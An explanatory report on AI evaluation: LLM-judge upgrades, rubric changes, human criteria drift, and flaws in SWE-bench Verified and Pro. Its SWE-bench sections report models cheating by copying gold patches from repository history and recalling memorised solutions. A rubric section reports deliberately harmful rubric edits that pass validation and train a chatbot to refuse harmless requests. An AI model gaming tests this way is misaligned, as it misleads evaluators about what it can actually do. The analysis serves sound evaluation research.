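
These results show that newer judges are not always stricter, though people often assume they are. Qwen's scores rose by roughly half a point. Gemma's shift on the wider pool could be zero (95% interval −0.03 to 0.26), so the anchors alone would have exaggerated the shift.

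Gemma's scores shifted little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang take this as a sign that the order of the proposals changed, but a judge could produce the same pattern by spreading its scores more widely. Their better evidence is that a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, fitted to the whole pool, removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap between them.

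Replacing a judge may improve the ranking as well as change it. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges, so a team that kept Gemma 3 for continuity would keep a worse ranking.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. The fault was therefore in how it turned its assessments into scores. A reworded prompt with the same meaning raised the spread of its scores on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the older version's 0.94. On 48 code-review tasks, the scores did not bunch at all, so a team can't assume that a result for one prompt and one kind of item holds for others.

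Some of the large change in the top 30% is ordinary noise. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version of Qwen twice, about a quarter of its selection changed. Of the change between versions, they attribute 12 points to the upgrade itself for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

For Mistral, the noise comparison implies a total change of about 34%, well below the 59% in the main results. With so many ties, the selection depends largely on how the software breaks them. Picking proposals at random would change 70% of the selection. The 93% is much firmer evidence that the judge had stopped working.

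### Why the same facts did not restore the old scores

A newer model may have more background knowledge. Qwen 3.6 identified 29% of the papers behind the proposals, and Qwen 3.5 identified 12%. If this difference in knowledge explains the gap between their scores, giving both versions the same information should close it.

Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical sheets of facts about each proposal, such as which algorithm it modified and which datasets it would use. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, which could be due to chance. Sheets of uninformative remarks, such as a definition of reinforcement learning, narrowed it by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. Including a sheet in the prompt seems to have mattered more than its contents.

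The fact sheets deliberately avoided evaluation and mentioned only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found. A second set of sheets listed defects and covered 29% of those flaws. In a test with only 33 proposals, the second set narrowed the gap for Qwen but had no detectable effect on Mistral. The experiment makes it unlikely that missing background facts explain the gap. An expert's notes on each proposal's main weaknesses might still narrow the gap between the two versions.

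### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang's audit runs the old and new judges on the anchors. It takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores bunched? | Over half are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Have items traded places? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
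| Has only the origin moved? | Over 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Recalibrate on the anchors |

They set these thresholds after seeing data from the three upgrades, so the audit's success on those upgrades is weak evidence that it works. They then tried the audit on two new pairs of models without changing the thresholds. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. The audit's result was "recalibrate" in both cases.

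That trial did not use the second question, because its fixed thresholds covered only bunching and changes in decisions. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each version. Under the audit's second question, the team should therefore have rescored. The same is true for Qwen, whose τ on the pool was 0.61 between versions and about 0.7 between repeated runs. So none of the upgrades for which Zhang and Yang measured repeat noise was a pure change of origin.

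Recalibration removed only some of the differences between the two GPT versions' decisions. The versions gave different accept-or-reject decisions on 33% of the wider pool of 220 proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%. If the funder accepts a fixed number of proposals, moving all the scores up or down by the same amount doesn't change which ones are accepted.

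For a collection this small, rescoring everything with the new judge costs about as much as the audit. A team should still run the first check, because rescoring with a judge like Mistral 3.2 would be useless. Recalibration makes more sense for a large archive of old scores, or when the team can no longer access the answers.

### How long a trained judge stays accurate

The shop could avoid its supplier's upgrades by training its own judge and keeping it fixed, but the chatbots it grades will still change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy such a judge loses when it grades answers from stronger models.

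The researchers used mathematics problems with known solutions. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The weaker group of models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three judges by three methods, once on the weaker models' answers and once on the stronger models'.

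All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A mismatch with the training data is a more likely cause than good models' mistakes being harder for anyone to spot, because eight of the nine judges trained on stronger models' answers did better on those than on the weaker ones. Training on the stronger answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

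A retrained judge can usually replace the old one for older answers too. Its accuracy on the weaker models' answers ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of a judge trained on those answers. For two of the three judges, continuing training on newer answers gave nearly the same accuracy on those answers as starting again.

Judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same group of models. A new product line could therefore make the shop's judge outdated sooner than a new chatbot would.

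Singh and colleagues simulated their timeline, and the two groups of models overlap in age. The results reflect how strong the models are more than when they were released. They also concern answers that are plainly right or wrong, so they don't show how quickly a judge of tone or helpfulness becomes outdated.

### Rewording the rubric

Changing the rubric can change the scores even if the judge model stays the same, and sometimes even when the change should make no difference. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the numbering of a scale but kept the description of each level. After they converted the scores back, the scores agreed less with the originals than those from a repeat run would have, and every judge was affected to some degree. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that translating the rubric into a fixed scoring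 specification and then adjusting the scores made the scores less sensitive to the order and wording of criteria.

Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when a criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed criteria for medical conversations, which should have reversed the verdict on the same answer, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, though the researchers checked them by hand.

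These two faults make a rubric edit hard to assess. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge may have ignored the edit, and if they change, the edit may have corrected them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports a clear case of correction. Clinicians in Japan revised the criteria of a medical benchmark, and a judge then graded the same answers against both versions. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and on 7.3% of the unaltered ones, where the changes were noise from grading twice.

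One answer told a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. It scored 0.51 under the earlier criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the revised criteria. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the earlier criterion for calling an ambulance, and 48 met the revised one. A monitor that treated every score change as a fault would have flagged this correction.

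The labelled examples used to check a new rubric have to resemble what the judge will grade. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes rubric edits that passed validation on a benchmark but reduced accuracy on a different dataset by up to 27.9 percentage points. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the full experiment.

Researchers had one language model repeatedly rewrite a rubric while another used each version to choose the better of two answers. They kept only the rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a benchmark, then selected the one that did worst on a sample of a second dataset. In the worst case, a rubric about harmlessness, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second dataset, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

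The 27.9 points therefore came from a deliberate search for harmful edits, and routine editing is unlikely to do as much damage. When the researchers edited rubrics only to improve the benchmark score, the same judge's accuracy on the other datasets changed by +2.4 to −4.7 points. The 27.9-point figure matters to a company that lets outsiders propose edits or uses software to optimise the wording against an unchecked target.

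Reading the rubric may not reveal the problem. In blind comparisons, human readers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. One rubric for helpfulness favoured short answers so strongly that a chatbot trained on judgments made with it gave one-token replies to questions that needed a brief explanation. Another treated refusal as the safest choice, and the resulting chatbot refused harmless requests. In tests on the two target datasets, a separate judge preferred these chatbots to ones trained with the original rubrics only 40% to 42% of the time.

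A majority vote of three judges reduced the worst loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points, because the same wording misled all three. Requiring the rubric to pass on a second benchmark did not reduce that loss, though it cut the largest loss on helpfulness from 9.5 points to 4.3. The shop would do better to label a few hundred of its own recent answers and compare the old and new rubrics on them.

Agreement between judges cannot replace human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels led judges to agree more with one another, but not with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reported that representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to increase judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it.

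### When human graders change their criteria

All of these checks rely on human labels, and people also change how they grade. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, collected their good-or-bad grades on some outputs, and looked for checks that matched those grades.

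The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the result criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were.

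Some disagreements appeared only in the examples. One participant did not want the model to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" at all, while another wanted it extracted without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for a hashtag symbol in the output and matched only the second participant's grades.

Some researchers treat changes in grading as error to be removed. Methods that calibrate a judge against expert labels assume that the experts have settled what they want. Zhang and Yang cite work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that corrects human labels for differences between graders. If one grader scores 0.3 points lower than the others on the same answers, a simple correction might add 0.3 to all of that grader's scores. This makes sense when the grader is tired or naturally harsh.

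Shankar and colleagues think that much of the drift is learning, and compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes and then regrading earlier work. They also doubt that criteria would settle even if people had more time, because each new kind of output can raise a question nobody had considered. Their evidence for this is limited because it comes from nine experienced developers, who each spent up to 40 minutes and almost all worked on the same task.

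Forcing graders to be consistent can hide what they have learned. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to match earlier grades, and this would have improved their score on a test of consistency.

But a revised criterion isn't always an improvement. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have corrected a needlessly strict rule, or the participants may have lowered their standard to suit a model that kept breaking it. Which explanation is right depends on what the extracted names are for, and that can't be determined from the grades. Lowering a standard to suit one model is especially risky when comparing models. If the shop's staff develop their criteria while reading only the current chatbot's answers, they may come to excuse its usual faults and penalise a new chatbot for different ones.

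To limit this bias while still learning from the answers, the shop can have staff read both chatbots' answers before settling the criteria for a comparison. Staff should record each change and the reason for it. A second person can then apply the old and new wording to a mix of early and late answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote them. If that person's grades change in the same way as the first grader's, the written criterion explains the change. If they don't, the first grader may have been inconsistent or may be using a criterion that is still unwritten.

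Some disagreement will remain even with careful wording. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites Borgohain and Mariathas's study of physician disagreement on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and notes that this disagreement limits how well any judge can do there.

A new criterion, like the new return policy, makes some of the shop's labels outdated. Suppose staff decide that a curt answer is acceptable if it is correct. Adding a constant to every old grade would not help, because only the grades of curt answers should change. As with a judge whose order has changed, staff have to regrade the affected answers and then estimate the judge's error rates again.

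## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark repaired, replaced and disputed

SWE-bench is one of the most widely used tests of whether AI systems can repair software. A computer can grade code by running it, but people decide what the computer checks, and those checks can be as faulty as a rubric for customer-service answers. OpenAI helped repair the benchmark in 2024, abandoned the repaired version in February 2026, recommended a replacement, and withdrew that recommendation in July.

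### From a bug report to a score

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a fault in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a change to the code that fixes it, usually with new tests. SWE-bench collects issues that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the AI system gets the text and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a change, called a patch, without seeing the tests or the programmer's fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

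A script applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the new patch fixes the fault. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the new patch breaks anything else. If a single test in either set fails, the task counts as unsolved. The score is the share of tasks the system solves.

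The construct is skill at fixing software, and the proxy is passing tests that a programmer wrote for one particular fix. That programmer had no reason to make the tests accept other solutions. A project's maintainers would also reject many of the patches that pass, according to a March 2026 report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests were too specific, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of the operating system or Python version. All three faults make capable models look worse than they are. In 2024 OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove them. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 they approved became SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the 500 tasks should take less than 15 minutes to fix. The research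 institute Epoch AI was confident at one point that Verified's error rate was relatively low.

### The audit of Verified

By February 2026, the best reported score on Verified had risen to 80.9%, but progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It ran its o3 model on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported.

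| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the issue did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has tests of the first kind. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The gold patch fixed this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function. If a solver gave the function any other name, such as `read_type_hint`, the task would count as unsolved even if the diagrams came out exactly as the user wanted, because Python would stop with an import error before running any tests.

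In sympy-18199, the tests go beyond the request. SymPy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p:

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

The issue is about a missing root. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. A solver can fix this by adding a check for that case. The gold patch also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. It also made the function work when p is a product of smaller numbers, as in x² ≡ 4 (mod 15), which has the roots 2, 7, 8 and 13. Someone who had read only the issue would have no reason to add this. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two issues.

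The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also calculates. If all 82 were unsolvable, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would solve 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that.

The models had probably not solved all the sound tasks, even though their scores were near the 83.6% ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 400 tasks (80.0%), including 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it solved only 369 of the 418 sound ones and failed the other 49. Its score came close to the ceiling partly because it passed tests that it should have failed.

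The audit also provides little information about the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. OpenAI selected tasks on which a model kept failing, which helps find tests that reject correct patches. This selection would have missed most tests that accept wrong patches, because models pass them. The 59.4% figure therefore applies to a hard subset and is not an estimate for Verified as a whole.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

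A model can pass the test for pylint-4551 if its training data included the gold patch and it can reproduce the function's name from it. Such exposure to test material, which researchers call contamination, is hard to avoid here because both the projects and the benchmark are public.

OpenAI first noticed this problem in its own model, GPT-5.2. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing SWE-bench, and an experienced Django developer might know it too. But this knowledge gives a model an advantage unrelated to its skill at fixing the fault.

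OpenAI then built an automated probe that gave GPT-5 15 turns per Verified task to get details of the task out of three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. A second judge model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

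All three models reproduced gold patches or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote a change to Django's rule for valid usernames, with the right line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the code verbatim. GPT-5.2, given a hint that Django should skip a database query when the username is missing, supplied the gold patch's exact condition, which also covers a missing password.

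This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not report for how many tasks. It also reports no control, such as running the probe on tasks written after the models' training data ended, which would show how often GPT-5 leaks an answer or a model guesses a short fix. A model that can recall a patch on request also does not necessarily use that memory when working on the task.

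OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it recommended instead. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. The difference in patch length weakens this comparison. Gold patches change a median of four lines in Verified and an average of 107 in Pro, so a model could have seen a Pro patch as often as a Verified one and still be unable to reproduce it.

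Other researchers have tried to measure how much contamination raises scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on code outside it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that Verified's tasks were chosen for their clear descriptions, which could make the right file easier to find. Its own audit found that many tasks were open to contamination but confirmed fewer actual cases.

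*BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten best systems on Verified. The scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would lower a score of 78% to about 69%. On tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. This would be expected if memory helps most on tasks that systems lack the skill to solve. But the recalculated scores cover a different set of tasks, and some of the fall could be because the removed tasks were easier for other reasons.

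### What SWE-bench Pro was meant to fix

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back for later checks, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies.

The design addresses both of Verified's problems. To discourage developers from training on the public tasks, Scale took them from projects with "copyleft" licences, which can oblige anyone who reuses the code to publish their own. This is a legal deterrent, and anyone can still download the code. To prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551, people rewrote each issue as a problem statement and a list of requirements, added function and class names where necessary, and checked the tests. Deng and colleagues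 stated that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable.

The best model at the time, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks, while leading models scored over 70% on Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns against attributing the whole gap to contamination, because Scale deliberately chose longer and harder tasks. Scores were lower still on the private code, where GPT-5 scored 14.9%, compared with 23.1% on the public set, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. This drop too could reflect either less contamination or harder projects.

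Pro spread quickly. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard because models were approaching the limit of earlier benchmarks, as the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI endorsed Pro in February, which added to its standing.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published a day after that endorsement, raised the first objection. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, that found many tests barely checked the feature in question. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass.

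Another test accepts only a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The original programmers mistakenly made it do the opposite, and their tests contained the same mistake. One of them checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and passes only if the result is "false". To pass, a patch has to reproduce the original bug and so violate the written requirements.

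Like any LLM judgments, Claude's verdicts need checking, but readers can confirm these two from the tests. A commenter on the post who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

### The audit of Pro

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion on 8 July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's three-part audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first analysed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before looking at the filter's analysis.

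The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and sorted the faults into four categories:

- tests that insist on details the instructions do not specify
- instructions that leave out something the tests require
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete patches pass
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour

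Both reviews found a large problem, but they are not independent, because both covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. OpenAI does not report reviewing a random sample of the other 445. If a tenth of those were also broken, the share of broken tasks would rise from 30% to about 36%. Including some unflagged tasks in the engineers' review would also have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

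### How a model can pass a broken test

By the time of the audit, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 30% of the tasks were broken and unsolvable, no score could exceed 70%. The best model passed 587 tasks, and only about 512 were sound, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

Lenient tests explain part of this, since they make a task easier to pass. OpenAI reports that agents found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and engineers found them in 9.4%. The faults in the other flawed tasks should have stopped an honest solver.

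| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| Highest possible score without those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Least number of those that a score of 80.3% requires | 26 | 36 |

These are minimums, because they assume that the model solved every other task. On either count, the best model passed at least a couple of dozen tasks that it should have failed. It may have guessed a function's name from the project's naming conventions, in which case "broken" was too strong a word for the task, or it may have reproduced the gold patch from its training data.

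A model that passes a task may also have looked up the answer. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes a leak in the test environment. Each task came with the project's complete history, including the commit (a saved change) that contained the gold patch, so an agent could search for a function's name and copy the solution. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent, a program that runs models on these tasks, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in 21 of 100 tasks. Datacurve, which released a rival benchmark in May, marked two Claude models as having cheated on over 12% of the tasks it reviewed. Copying the gold patch also passes tests like Flipt's, which a correct solution would fail.

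The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models copying solutions from the repository history.

Datacurve also reported that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Morph says the tests misgraded roughly a third of trials, which is right only if both figures are shares of all trials. If they are separate error rates for wrong and correct patches, the tests misgraded between 8.5% and 24% of trials.

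Later scores are well above both ceilings. Morph's page lists 95.0% on Verified for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9% on Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, both self-reported by Anthropic. The first score equals 475 tasks passed, including at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. The second equals 657, including at least 145 that are broken by OpenAI's estimate. Either most of the "broken" tasks are passable, or the models have information that the instructions don't give them. A pass looks the same in both cases, so the scores alone can't show which is true. Researchers could test this by renaming the required functions in both the tests and the gold patch, then checking which models still write the old names.

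### A third version

Scale released a second version of Pro's public set on 22 September 2026, reducing it from 731 tasks to 642. Agents now work offline, and the script grades their patches in a fresh environment. Scale Labs' description of the benchmark still presents the original 731 tasks and does not mention OpenAI's audit.

Removing 89 tasks would not remove all of the 200 to 249 that OpenAI considered broken. Scale may have repaired the rest or disagreed about them. It reports that the gold patches pass on all 642 tasks, which rules out impossible tests but does not show that the tests are fair. The gold patch for pylint-4551, for example, passes that task's tests even though they are unfair. A "SWE-Bench Pro Verified" had also appeared by November, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites it.

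Each repair breaks the comparison with earlier results. The model that solved 587 of the 731 tasks scored 80.3%. On the 642 tasks left after Scale removed 89, the same model would score between 77.6%, if it had passed all 89, and 91.4%, if it had failed them all.

Developers who kept the result for each task can easily recalculate an old score on the remaining tasks, but only if the tasks and the grading are otherwise unchanged. Scale also changed the grading, so the safe method is to run the old models again, as it is when a new judge changes the order of the scores. Some of those models are no longer available. A careless user may not notice the change, because the command that used to download the 731 tasks now downloads the 642.

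Scores also depend on the software around the model. Morph lists GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro with OpenAI's setup and 41.0% with Scale's. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and warns that it made major changes to its setup in February 2026. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, and in February it called for more private ones. Private tasks would reduce contamination but be harder to check. Outsiders found the faults in the NodeBB and Flipt tasks because anyone could read the tests.

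### An auditor that also competes

OpenAI, which sells coding models, withdrew its support from both benchmarks when a competitor was ahead. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on Verified, with GPT-5.2 just behind at 80.0%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the July retraction coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 64.6% on Pro, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, according to the developers' own figures on Morph's page.

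This is a reason to scrutinise the timing and the choice of tasks. For Verified, OpenAI audited the tasks that its own model, o3, failed, so the sample would have missed a test that was unfair to Claude but easy for o3. There is less reason to doubt the faults themselves. Anyone can see that the Pylint test imports a name that the issue doesn't contain, and the blogger, the commenter and Artificial Analysis had all criticised Pro before OpenAI did. OpenAI also had to admit that it had recommended Pro less than five months earlier without finding these problems.

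An audit would be more convincing if no single developer chose the tasks. Several developers could each submit the tasks their models fail and a random sample of those they pass, and engineers could review them without knowing who submitted each one. The two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews, so sharing the work would also save money.

### Scoring an attempt that cheats

Even with perfect tests, evaluators have to decide how to score a model that passes by copying the answer. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the attempts that involved cheating are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

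The choice can greatly affect METR's main metric, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the example, the model's success rate is below one half under the first rule, so its time horizon would be shorter than these tasks. Under the other two rules the rate is above one half, and the time horizon would be longer.

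In June 2026, METR published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by counting it as success. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are rough at best.

The lowest figure suits a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over without supervision, since a copied or faked solution is useless to it. But that figure may understate the model's skill, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Discarding the attempts that used shortcuts avoids this problem, but assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out what the model can do without cheating.
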